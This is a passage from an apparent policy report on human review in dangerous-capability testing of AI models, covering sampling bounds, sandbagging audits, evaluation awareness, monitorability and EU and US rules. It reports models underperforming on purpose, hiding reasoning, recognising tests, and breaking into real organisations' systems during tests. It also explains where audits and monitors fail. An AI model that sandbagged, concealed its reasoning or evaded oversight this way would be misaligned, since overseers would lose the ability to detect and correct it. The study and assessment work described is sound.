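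(0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7) ≈ 15%

If the testers would find the capability 95% of the time when it is present, the chance that the model has it falls to about 2% when they find nothing. A thorough search that finds nothing is therefore evidence that the capability is absent, and Barnett and Thiergart probably underrate this evidence. But they are right that testers have no principled way to tell whether they have brought out a model's full capabilities, so nobody knows whether 60% or 95% is the right figure for a particular team.

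### How far experts agree

Experts may disagree about how dangerous a model's capabilities are even when the model isn't hiding them. Public figures on how closely experts agree about weapons or hacking plans are hard to find. In a study by Goldfarb and colleagues, experts who labelled AI-written news answers agreed less about political neutrality than about the type of source an answer cited, and judging whether an attack plan would work seems more like judging neutrality. Among the chemists who tested Mythos 5.1, two rated its help highly and a third gave it zero.

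Averaging the three chemists' scores would be misleading. If two of them really got specialist-level help, the model can provide it, even if the third got none. Anthropic would learn more by showing the third chemist the other two's transcripts. The third might find errors that the other two missed, or might agree that the help was good, which would suggest that the third had asked the wrong questions.

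The rule for combining graders' verdicts also matters. Suppose that each of three graders misses 20% of dangerous answers and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones, and that their mistakes are independent:

| Rule for treating an answer as dangerous | Dangerous answers missed | Harmless answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One grader decides alone | 20% | 10% |
| At least two of three flag it | 10.4% | 2.8% |
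| Any one of three flags it | 0.8% | 27.1% |

A majority vote is the best of these for most purposes, but it still misses a tenth of the dangerous answers. For a first pass, an assessor should probably let any one grader flag an answer, then have someone recheck the flagged answers. The real gain would be smaller than in the table, because experts who trained in the same field tend to miss the same things.

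### Human baselines

Assessors often compare a model's score with a human baseline, which is the score of human experts. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 such baselines and concluded that most of the comparisons weren't very trustworthy. Many studies tested too few people, or in effect gave the people and the models different tasks.

Testing only a few experts gives an imprecise estimate of how well experts perform on average. Suppose the experts in a study average 22% on a quiz, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. With five experts, the 95% confidence interval for the true average runs from about 3% to 41%. With 50, it runs from about 18% to 26%. A model that scores 35% has clearly beaten the average expert if the study tested 50 experts, but five would be too few to tell.

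A bad baseline can make a model look more or less dangerous than it is. Experts who are hurried or bored will score badly, which makes the model look more dangerous. If the researchers recruit only the best people in the field, the model may score below them even though it already surpasses anyone an attacker could hire. Underestimating the danger is the worse mistake for safety. The baseline group, like the participants in an uplift trial, should therefore match the people in the threat scenario.

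### What the forecasters expected

Active Site's laboratory trial gave an unusual chance to test experts' judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that Active Site approached the institute in August 2025, while the trial was running. The institute then asked experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting events) to predict the trial's results and to state in advance how different results would change their estimates of biological risk.

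The trial found no significant effect on completing the core tasks, which surprised most people in both groups. One of the trial's researchers, writing for METR, says several people then lowered their estimates of the current risk somewhat. The researcher also notes that OpenAI's o3 had already outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. The experts knew about results like this and seem to have overestimated how well they would carry over to the laboratory.

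This should lower confidence in any expert who infers what people could do with a model from its quiz scores, as release committees often must. But this was only one trial, and its results were compatible with a doubling of the success rate. Someone who predicted a modest benefit could have been right even though the trial didn't detect one. The experts overestimated how much novices would gain, which doesn't show that they would also overestimate what a model could do for a trained biologist.

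The forecasters' estimates of biological risk fell in a notably narrower range after they had seen the results and one another's forecasts. The estimates may not have improved, because people who see their colleagues' answers may move towards them whether or not those answers are good, and the forecasters received both kinds of information. A developer that consults a panel of experts should collect their estimates privately before any discussion, and keep these as well as the estimates made afterwards.

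Forecasts have an advantage over most expert verdicts because someone can check them later. The statement that a model "falls short of CB-2", for example, is hard to score. If experts had to predict something more specific, such as how many of 20 graduate students would produce a workable protocol with the model, they would build up a track record.

### Checking a model that knows more

When a model outscores specialists in their own field, it's unclear whether they can still check its work. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on the virology quiz on which experts average about 0.22. Suppose the model and an expert answer the same question independently and exactly one of them is right. The relative chances are:

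Only the model is right: 0.58 × 0.78 ≈ 0.45

Only the expert is right: 0.22 × 0.42 ≈ 0.09

When the model and an expert disagreed, the model would be right about 83% of the time. An expert who overruled it from memory would usually be wrong, and would make the model look less capable than it is.

Checking an answer is often easier than producing one, in hacking and in other fields. Graders found that Mythos 5.2 had cited papers of only superficial relevance. They had to read the papers to see this, but they didn't have to know more than the model. Experts who couldn't do a whole task themselves can still check the references, the arithmetic and whether each step follows from the last.

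Human reviewers have more trouble judging an unfamiliar method than a familiar one. A biologist may reject an unusual protocol that would work, or accept one because it reads well.

Length is also an obstacle. The METR post asks how anyone is supposed to go through hundreds of pages to notice where a model gave wrong advice. The heaviest user in Active Site's trial exchanged 1.4 million tokens with the models. If that was all English text, it is roughly a million words and would take about 70 hours to read.

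### What a clean sample rules out

Reviewers who can't read everything can read a random sample. Let p be the share of all transcripts that contain something dangerous. A randomly chosen transcript is clean with probability 1 − p, so the probability that n of them are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a long run of clean transcripts would be a remarkable piece of luck. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which the chance of that luck is just 5%, which leads to the same formula as for a model that fails every run:

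(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Clean transcripts read | Share that could still be dangerous |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If reviewers find no dangerous behavior in n randomly sampled transcripts, the 95% upper confidence bound on its rate is about 3/n, which is a good approximation for samples of 30 or more. An executive who skims five transcripts and sees no dangerous behavior before approving a release has ruled out very little, because with a sample that small the upper bound is about 45%.

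The calculation assumes that the reader recognises every dangerous case. If the reader spots only a share s of them, the bound must be divided by s. With 300 transcripts, a reader who spots half the dangerous ones can rule out only rates above 2%, and one who spots a tenth can rule out only rates above 10%. A reader who can't recognise the danger at all can't rule out any rate, however many transcripts they read.

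A clean sample can't be used to estimate s, the share of dangerous transcripts the reader catches. The best way to estimate it is to add transcripts known to be dangerous. If the reader catches all of 20 planted cases, s is at least 86% with 95% confidence, and the bound for 300 clean transcripts rises only to about 1.2%. This works only if the planted cases are as hard to spot as real ones, which is hard to arrange when the model can draw on more virology than the people writing them know.

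The sample also has to come from all the relevant transcripts, or reviewers can miss incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during hacking tests that were supposed to have no internet connection. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought the model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. But its automated search for those transcripts had missed some. In August, while preparing material for METR, the company noticed the missing transcripts and found in them a fourth incident that closer reading of the original 141,000 could not have uncovered.

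Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Those four tested the search much as planted cases would, but the sample was small, and finding all four is compatible with catching as few as 47% of such incidents.

Random sampling is unlikely to catch rare events. If each of the first three incidents took up one transcript, a random sample of 300 from the 141,000 transcripts would have had about a 0.6% chance of including any of them. Reviewers need a targeted search to find something that rare. Random samples are more useful for measuring common problems and for checking whether the targeted search is missing things.

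### Capabilities that testers don't draw out

However carefully reviewers read, they can judge only what is in the transcripts. Barnett and Thiergart give an example from a test of hacking skill. In the first results, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. A later project, Naptime, gave the same model better scaffolding, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. An expert who had read every original transcript would have correctly reported that the model kept failing.

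GPT-4 Turbo is an old model, and newer models trained to use tools may need less help to show what they can do. RAND's work with simple prompts to Claude Code suggests that this is already true for hacking. Barnett and Thiergart considered the possibility in 2024 but thought it very uncertain.

To assess the risk of misuse, testers need to find only what an attacker could find. They can have advantages over attackers, such as a version of the model without refusals and the ability to train it further, but they lose these advantages if someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them. Finding what an attacker could find is not enough to assess a model that acts on its own, since it could use abilities that no person has discovered.

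In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) set out what has to be true before a failed test counts as evidence that a model is safe. The testers must have thought of every relevant route to harm and got the model's best performance, and a model that fails the stand-in task must be unable to do the dangerous one. An expert can make a decent case for these assumptions when the danger is an amateur with a known pathogen. Barnett and Thiergart think nobody yet knows how to justify them for a model acting on its own.

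Reviewers can also run out of tests that are hard enough. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's capabilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR reported that it couldn't set the bound. It still judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model sometimes misread nuanced instructions and chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. METR also relied on the trend from earlier models and a little information from Anthropic. This approach is sensible when the tests are too easy, but the judgement depends partly on the mistakes METR happened to see, and better scaffolding might prevent some of them.

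### Looking for models that underperform on purpose

Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, makes failures even harder to interpret. The law firm CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) summarises the AI Security Institute's position at the start of the year, which was that models could sometimes sandbag when prompted, but there was no evidence yet that they did so spontaneously. The institute has nevertheless tested whether people could detect sandbagging.

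*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a contest between two teams of three or four people. One team prepared five models, of which two underperformed on some tests and three were honest. The other team, the auditors, had 160 person-hours to work out which were which. They could read transcripts, try different prompts, take measurements inside the models, and compare the models with a weaker one known to be honest.

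The auditors classified only one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the two underperforming models and wrongly flagged all three honest ones. Declaring every model honest would have given them three correct answers, though they would have missed both underperforming models.

In a second stage, the auditors had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. They found the underperforming model they had missed, but still classified only two of the five models correctly. They must therefore have again wrongly flagged at least two of the three honest models.

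Much of the auditors' trouble came from reading transcripts and rewriting prompts, the methods closest to ordinary human review. The first team had given the models harmless quirks, and the auditors mistook odd behaviour in honest models for signs of deception. Prompts meant to get a model to "admit" to sandbagging were also unreliable, according to AISI. In an easier practice round, when the first team made only a token effort to win, reading transcripts had mostly been enough, although the auditors still missed one underperforming model.

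False alarms make audits less useful. If auditors flag every honest model, developers will soon learn to ignore the warnings, which will then no longer help anyone decide which model needs more work.

The contest was small, with ten models across both rounds and one team of auditors, so it can't give reliable error rates. The tests had clear right answers, and sandbagging may be harder to spot in open-ended work. The researchers trained the models directly to underperform, which is closer to what a dishonest developer would do than to a model hiding something for its own reasons. Taylor, Black and colleagues think a model that reasoned about its strategy could be easier to catch, because auditors might read its reasoning, or harder, because it might adapt to their methods.

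### When the model can tell it's being tested

A model with evaluation awareness might behave well only because it recognises the test. This most directly affects judgements about its propensities, or what it tends to do. A model that notices it is in a hacking exercise may still hack as well as it can, but a reviewer can't assume that any restraint it shows there would continue outside the exercise. If the model also had a reason to look weak, it could sandbag, deliberately performing below its ability.

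Reading more test transcripts doesn't show how a model behaves in ordinary use if the model can tell when it is being tested. Three thousand clean transcripts can put a tight bound on how often it does something dangerous, but only in tests. In its March 2026 review of Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6, METR (2026) disagreed with the company mainly over this issue, because it thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the evidence that the model was well behaved.

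Reviewers have often relied on a model's visible reasoning, the text it writes while working out an answer. If the model wrote that it was in a test and should fail, a reviewer could read that. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than the AI Security Institute had expected.

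The institute measured how hard a maths problem a model could solve without writing down any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng. The best earlier result was about six minutes. Deciding to get a quiz question wrong probably takes much less thought than either. A reviewer who finds nothing suspicious in the written reasoning therefore has weaker evidence than with an older model.

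Recent models are also better at leaving specified things out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. The institute tested this only with explicit instructions and gives no figures for how often it happens in ordinary use. The institute still considers monitoring useful, but its summary of the findings, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), makes clear that the trend matters for investigating incidents as well as preventing them.

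### METR's low-confidence agreement

METR, an outside reviewer, was frank about such limits in its October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report. The report concerned the danger that Anthropic's models might act against people's wishes in high-stakes settings. Anthropic argued, among other things, that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning dangerous abilities that its tests had not revealed. Among the report's limitations, Anthropic listed that these capabilities might be stronger, and evaluation awareness more common, than it believed.

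Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed a report by Anthropic and agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or the way it had trained the models to behave. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. They also described their review as "relatively lightweight", because it relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

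METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, but its reviewers also thought the methods might not have detected a high risk. These two opinions are consistent because the reviewers had other reasons to think the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Those reasons will weaken with each new model, so the evidence about safeguards and training will have to improve to replace them.

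### Further training

The most encouraging result from the sandbagging contest is that auditors can find a model's true score without detecting that it is underperforming on purpose. Training on a single correct demonstration of the test task restored full performance in every underperforming model. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so the auditors couldn't use it to tell the two kinds apart. Assessors of dangerous capabilities can mostly ignore that problem, because if training raises a model's score, the higher score is the one that matters, whatever the reason for the lower one.

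The demonstration has to be of the same kind of task as the one being tested, because training on other tasks didn't work, and neither did general training against refusals. Someone must therefore produce a correct example for each dangerous skill being tested. The auditors could use up to 16 examples, which a stronger model wrote to stand in for the few that people might have time to write. This would be a good use of specialists, who could write a handful of worked answers more easily than they could detect sandbagging in thousands of transcripts.

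People can't write demonstrations of skills that nobody has. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a new type of security flaw that a model could find and people haven't. Taylor, Black and colleagues also warn that models trained to underperform may be easier to restore to full performance than models that underperform deliberately without such training. For now, training seems to work well for uncovering hidden skills that people already understand, but poorly for skills beyond those of experts.

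### Measurements inside the model

Auditors can also examine the numbers inside a model as it produces an answer. They train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to recognise patterns that go with deception, then run it during the test. In the contest, a probe correctly indicated deception across many tasks in one underperforming model, where reading the transcripts had not. In principle, a probe could help when a model writes little or no reasoning.

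Probes also raised false alarms, because of the same harmless quirks that misled people. The auditors found the results hard to interpret and didn't know how far to trust them. After the contest, the researchers tried other internal methods and some looked promising, but by then the researchers knew which models were which. For now, probes are best used to decide which models and tasks people should examine more closely.

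Evidence from outside formal tests can help address evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests alongside monitoring during training and internal use, simulations of deployment, and audits by people who try to expose bad behaviour. An employee's real task gives a model fewer signs that it is being tested. But ordinary work may never require a dangerous skill, so records of it are better evidence of a model's tendencies than of its capabilities.

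### Safety margins

If reviewers can't tell how much they have missed, a developer can allow for the possible error by requiring stronger safeguards well before a model's measured capabilities reach the dangerous level. Anthropic took a similar approach when it treated Mythos 5.1 as having passed CB-1 without being sure that it had.

Choosing the size of the margin is difficult. A developer could make it at least as large as the rise in its earlier models' scores in the year after release, as users found better prompts and tools. This would work if scores usually rose by five or ten points, but GPT-4 Turbo's rose by 66, and a margin that large would put almost any model over the threshold. Barnett and Thiergart add that developers who use a margin assume that warning signs come first, whereas a milder skill and the dangerous one could appear together in the same new model.

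A developer can also treat the verdict as provisional. If it keeps a model on its own servers and a later trial finds more uplift than expected, it can tighten the safeguards. The METR post suggests running in-depth trials about twice a year, and says that a few months at a somewhat higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. The safeguards would have to be ready before the trial ended, because they take months to build. This doesn't work for a model whose weights are public, since the developer can't take back the copies.

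## Does human oversight in use make a capability less dangerous?

If reviewers find that a model can break into a water company's network, its developer might reply that the model never will, because a person has to approve each command before it runs. People disagree about how much weight an assessment should give to this safeguard.

Some people would measure what the model can do without supervision, because supervision is easy to lose. A user who gets bored of clicking "approve" can write a few lines of code that approve everything. Anyone who steals a model's weights, or downloads them because the developer published them, can run the model unsupervised. Supervision can also fail while it's in place. The auditors in the sandbagging contest misjudged most of the models despite having days to study them, and a person approving commands may have only a few seconds for each.

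Others reply that harm depends on circumstances, so assessors should judge a model in the setting where people will use it. A hospital's security team might read every command a model proposes, while a gang might leave the same model running unattended overnight. An assessor who looks only at capability will rate the two set-ups the same, and the developer may then withhold a useful tool from the hospital.

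Human oversight can make accidents less likely. If a model misreads an instruction and is about to delete a company's backups, an attentive person can reject the command. The argument for oversight is much weaker for misuse, because the person approving the commands may be the attacker. That person may even make the model more dangerous, as the professional hackers did when they coached Larkfield's invented model past step eight. To assess misuse, assessors should therefore also test the model with a competent accomplice.

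A simple formula shows how much supervision can achieve. Let s be the share of otherwise successful attacks that supervisors stop, and q the share of attacks in which the attacker has a version of the model with no supervisors. The share of the original danger that remains is:

q + (1 − q)(1 − s)

If 10% of attackers avoid supervision and supervisors stop 95% of the other attacks, 14.5% of the danger remains. Raising the proportion supervisors stop to 99% would reduce the remaining danger to about 11%. Cutting the share of attackers who avoid supervision to 1% instead would reduce it to about 6%. Once supervision is fairly good, a developer gains more by making it hard to avoid than by improving it further. Attackers also choose their route, so the share who avoid supervision will rise if there is an easy way to use the model unsupervised.

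The formula gives the remaining danger only as a fraction of the original, so an assessor still has to find out what the model can do unsupervised to know how much danger is left. It makes sense to measure that capability first, and then test human oversight separately as a safeguard.

### How the EU Code combines the two views

The European Commission's final *Code of Practice* (2025) includes oversight in two of its lists of possible sources of risk. The list of affordances includes the "level of human oversight (e.g. degree of model autonomy)", and the list of capabilities includes "capabilities to evade human oversight". A developer therefore has to consider how closely people will supervise the model and whether the model could evade their supervision. The two are connected, because the same supervision offers less protection against a model that can hide what it is doing.

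The Code gives no formula for combining them, but it puts capability first. For dangers such as weapons and hacking, signatories commit to defining their risk tiers in terms of capabilities. They may add other measures, such as estimates of risk, which supervision could affect, but these can't replace capability. Signatories also have to leave a safety margin in case people circumvent or switch off the safeguards. Since the Code's definition of "model" generally includes versions with few or no safeguards, a developer can't assess only the closely supervised version it plans to sell.

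The wording on oversight took four versions to settle:

| Version | Oversight as an affordance | Evasion as a capability | Name of the related risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | "Human oversight" | None | Loss of control |
| Second draft, December 2024 | "Level of human oversight (e.g. degree of autonomy of the model)" | None | Loss of human oversight |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Same as the second draft | "Capability to evade human oversight" | Loss of control |
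| Final Code, July 2025 | "level of human oversight (e.g. degree of model autonomy)" | "capabilities to evade human oversight" | Loss of control |

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) used the words "human oversight" without making clear what about oversight a developer should consider. The Commission's second draft treated oversight as a matter of degree and gave autonomy as the example. It mentioned evading oversight only in its description of a broader risk, "Loss of human oversight".

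The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) added evasion to the capabilities and restored the name "Loss of control" because stakeholders found it clearer. That name is also more accurate, since people may still be able to watch a model they can no longer stop.

The third draft listed "Autonomy" both as a capability and in the affordance item, which could confuse readers. The final Code renamed the capability "capabilities to operate autonomously". That makes it easier to distinguish what a model can do alone from what its users let it do alone. A model might be able to work unattended for a day even if its user checks on it every minute.

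The affordance item is still incomplete, because "level" suggests a single scale from no oversight to constant oversight. A criminal who approves every command would rank near the top of that scale. Developers should also record who oversees the model and whether that person would want to stop an attack.

### Human involvement in the American definitions

Two American states have made human involvement part of the legal definition of a catastrophe. *California SB 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident.

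The model must also have behaved in one of three ways the law lists. Two are giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and evading the control of its developer or user. The other is engaging in "conduct with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", where that conduct is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

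New York's RAISE Act reached California's wording on human oversight in stages. An early print of the New York State Legislature's bill covered a model that "acts with limited human intervention". The version passed in June 2025 changed this to "no meaningful human intervention". Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment on 27 March 2026 that replaced the text before it took effect, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended law, the Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, matches California's oversight wording exactly and applies from 1 January 2027. It also lowers the casualty threshold from 100 people to more than 50.

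On the natural reading, each change to New York's oversight clause made it narrower. The early bill could cover an attack in which a person had intervened once or twice. The June 2025 version excluded such an attack if the intervention was meaningful, but still covered one that a person had watched closely without intervening. The final wording excludes that attack too if the watching was meaningful. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) rightly calls California's and New York's definitions identical, but it shortens the clause to "no meaningful human intervention", which would cover more than either law does.

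### What "meaningful" leaves undecided

Neither law defines "meaningful". California's Department of Technology has to review SB 53's definitions of frontier models and their developers every year, but not the law's other definitions.

The answer depends heavily on what counts as oversight. An attacker might type one instruction and leave the model unattended, a clerk might approve 300 commands an hour without understanding them, or someone might read the logs the next day. A court would have to decide which of these people, if any, had exercised meaningful oversight.

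SB 833, a California bill on AI in critical infrastructure run by state agencies, describes human oversight as a person monitoring the system in real time and approving its actions beforehand. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, periodic review can replace prior approval if that would be too disruptive. These arrangements offer very different protection. Claude Code solved each of RAND's hacking challenges in under an hour, so a person who reviewed such an agent's actions every evening could find an attack only after it was over.

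Neither law requires the human overseer to be trying to prevent harm. Under a literal reading, a criminal who closely directs a model through a billion-dollar cyberattack is providing meaningful human supervision, so the attack falls outside that clause. A court might well resist this reading, but the wording allows it. The clause on weapons applies whether or not a human supervises the model, and it covers the help a model gives a person. Criminal law already applies to both the person directing the cyberattack and the person building the weapon, so it doesn't explain why the clauses differ.

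A developer who followed the literal reading would look for attacks a model could carry out alone, and might leave out how much the model helps human hackers. The EU Code covers both, because its description of cyber risk includes making attacks much easier for malicious actors.

A developer also can't satisfy the American definitions just by pointing to a supervised product. The definitions concern foreseeable risks, and it's foreseeable that some users will switch supervision off. They also cover storing a model, not just using it, so a developer should consider before release what a thief could do with the weights.

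### Who should assess the finished product

An AI system is the product that someone builds around a model, with its own interface, tools and rules about who approves what. Hundreds of companies may build systems on the same model. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, a paper in the German parliament's lobby register, gives industry's case against making the model's developer assess all of those systems.

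The paper asks the drafters to drop provisions for testing a model in every present and future deployment that might be relevant to a risk. It would limit developers to work they can do entirely on the model, and leave the rest to the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. It also objects to monitoring inside customers' products, which could threaten privacy and conflict with the obligations of heavily regulated customers. Developers would instead investigate and act on reports from the companies that build and use the systems.

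The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) gives a reason to examine risks at the level of the model. Many applications share one model, so it can amplify existing risks through its scale as well as through new capabilities. The group was mainly concerned with fundamental rights, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination, but the reasoning also applies to hacking. If a model has a dangerous skill, every product built on it may inherit that skill, and it would be wasteful for each builder to discover this separately. Rules for products also do little about criminals who build attack tools at home, since they are unlikely to carry out risk assessments.

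The final Code partly accommodates industry. It applies to developers of models and not to AI systems as such, but developers should take account of reasonably foreseeable software around the model. Tests have to reflect uses that the developer plans or is considering, and known uses of similar models that it can't rule out for its own, which are far fewer than all possible deployments. Developers also have to monitor the model inside any products they run themselves.

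As industry rightly points out, a developer can't inspect every customer's approval process, so it can't count on human supervision when judging how dangerous a model is. The developer can itself test the model without it, so industry's argument supports those who want such a test. Customers who rely on human approval are better placed to test whether it works. They should also tell the developer if their tools make the model more capable than it was in the original tests, as better scaffolding did for GPT-4 Turbo.

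### One cyber capability in three settings

Suppose Larkfield tests a new model on its copy of the water company's network. With no supervision and no refusals, the model reaches the pump controls in 40 of 100 runs. Larkfield is considering three ways to release it.

The most cautious way for Larkfield to sell the model is as a supervised service, in which its own staff approve every command that would touch a customer's network. When professional hackers pose as customers and disguise their attacks as maintenance work, four of their 100 attempts succeed. Larkfield could also sell the model as an unsupervised agent that refuses obvious hacking requests but otherwise runs its own commands. In that form, 30 of 100 attempts succeed.

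The last option is to publish the weights. Larkfield's specialists remove the model's refusals and train it further on hacking tasks, to imitate what a capable group could do with the weights. The model then succeeds in 55 of 100 runs.

| Finding | Supervised service | Unsupervised agent | Public weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best performance anyone has got from the model | 55 of 100 | 55 of 100 | 55 of 100 |
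| Success in the conditions of use | 4 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 55 of 100 |
| Larkfield's chance to stop an attack | Before each command runs | When it notices and closes the account | None |
| Whether Larkfield can withdraw the model | Yes | Yes | No |

The top row is the same in every column because it describes the model, which doesn't change with how Larkfield sells it. Before the extra training, Larkfield would have written 40 there. It now writes 55 in every column, including the one for the supervised service, because a thief could take the weights from Larkfield's servers and do the same training. If the model's best performance is over Larkfield's threshold, the model is over the threshold in all three settings.

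The other rows depend on the setting, and they can justify different decisions. Larkfield might reasonably offer the supervised service to vetted customers but refuse to publish the weights. The four successes are limited evidence, though, because with only 100 attempts the true rate could plausibly be as high as 10%. Even at 4%, an attacker who tried 20 times under new names would have about a 56% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts were independent and the staff never noticed the pattern. A single attempt with the public weights has about the same chance of success.

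The American definitions would divide the cases differently. Their clause on cyberattacks would cover a sufficiently damaging attack by the unsupervised agent, but might not cover an equally damaging one that slipped past attentive staff in the supervised service. With public weights, the answer would depend on whether the person who downloaded the model directed the attack or let the model run on its own. Larkfield can't know that in advance, but it can foresee that some people will let the model run on its own.

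If Larkfield later replaces approval of every command with spot checks, it will have to measure success in the supervised service again. It won't need to retest the model itself unless someone finds a way to improve its performance.

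## What regulatory codes now ask of human reviewers

Larkfield, the fictional developer, chose for itself how to involve people in its tests. A real developer that offers a powerful model in the European Union also has legal duties, two of which are easy to confuse.

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing. Developers must also assess and reduce the risks. Article 14, the Act's rule on human oversight, applies instead to high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Their makers must design them so that people can supervise them in use and, when necessary, overrule or stop them.

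Article 14 therefore doesn't require anyone to take part in a dangerous-capability assessment, and a developer can't meet Article 55 by promising that someone will approve a model's actions. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

Article 55 is only a few lines long, so most of the detail is in the EU Code. Signing is voluntary but should mean less paperwork and more legal certainty, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. It lists 21 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta and the leading Chinese developers aren't on the list, but Article 55 still binds any of them that offers such a model in the EU, and they have to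 show compliance in some other way. The Code also states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). In September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could also recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

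Under Article 92 (reproduced in Springlex's *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations*), the Commission may also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. It will probably need them, since its evaluation unit has a staff of 36, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions about Article 55 for developers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in October that the requests covered external evaluation, security and the monitoring of how models are used. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that OpenAI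 and Anthropic received requests after their models had broken into other organisations' systems. Both companies had already volunteered documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient.

These cases have raised the legal question of whether the Act covers tests done before a model's release. Its definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Lawyers cited in Constantin's article argue that the Act therefore doesn't cover such tests. If they're right, the AI Office may have little power over how a developer tests an unreleased model or who supervises the testing. But the exemption can't sensibly excuse a developer from completing the tests before release, since Article 55 would then require almost nothing. The AI Office could still ask for the evidence once the model is released.

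### The Code's commitments, job by job

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* has commitments on the six jobs in different parts of its safety and security chapter, but no section on human review. Most of these commitments don't require a person to do the work.

| Job | What signatories commit to | Must a person do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Prober | Open-ended testing of the model | Not stated |
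| Trial participant | Nothing specific, since uplift studies are only an example of a method | Only if the developer chooses to run a trial |
| Grader | Results free of flaws in method, for example through blind grading | Not stated |
| Helper | Enough engineering support to find and fix bugs and refusals | Not stated |
| Supervisor | Isolated environments for models, and reports of serious incidents | Not for watching a test |
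| Decision-maker | Going ahead only if the risks are acceptable | Yes, in effect, because managers hold the responsibility |

The firmest commitment on testing methods is Measure 3.2's requirement that evaluations include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour and for the limits of the model's capabilities. This addresses the complaint that fixed tests find only the dangers their writers thought of. However, a developer could have another AI model do this testing and still comply with the wording.

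The same measure lists red-teaming and uplift studies as examples, alongside question sets, benchmarks and simulations. Under the Code's glossary, a list that follows "including" is a minimum. This list follows "examples" instead, so a signatory can leave out any of the methods.

A regulator could still argue that some models need an uplift trial. Signatories promise evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art", which the glossary defines as the forefront of research, beyond what developers generally accept as best practice. Researchers have now run randomised trials with novices in both biology and hacking, so a developer who used only quiz scores to judge how much a model could help novices cause harm would have to justify that choice. The developer's best defence is in the Code's opening recitals, which allow a less advanced method if it can conclusively rule out the risk. That exception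 might cover a weak model that fails easy tests, but almost certainly not one that outscores virologists.

The lighter tests that signatories run during development, such as when training reaches a certain amount of compute, can be fully automated and needn't meet the standards for the main evaluations. A worrying result can lead to a deeper assessment, though the Code doesn't define "worrying". The full process is required only before the model goes on the market, or when something later undermines the case for its safety. A developer could therefore use a powerful model internally for months without any specialist testing it. This is a serious gap, because OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test.

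### Graders and repeatable results

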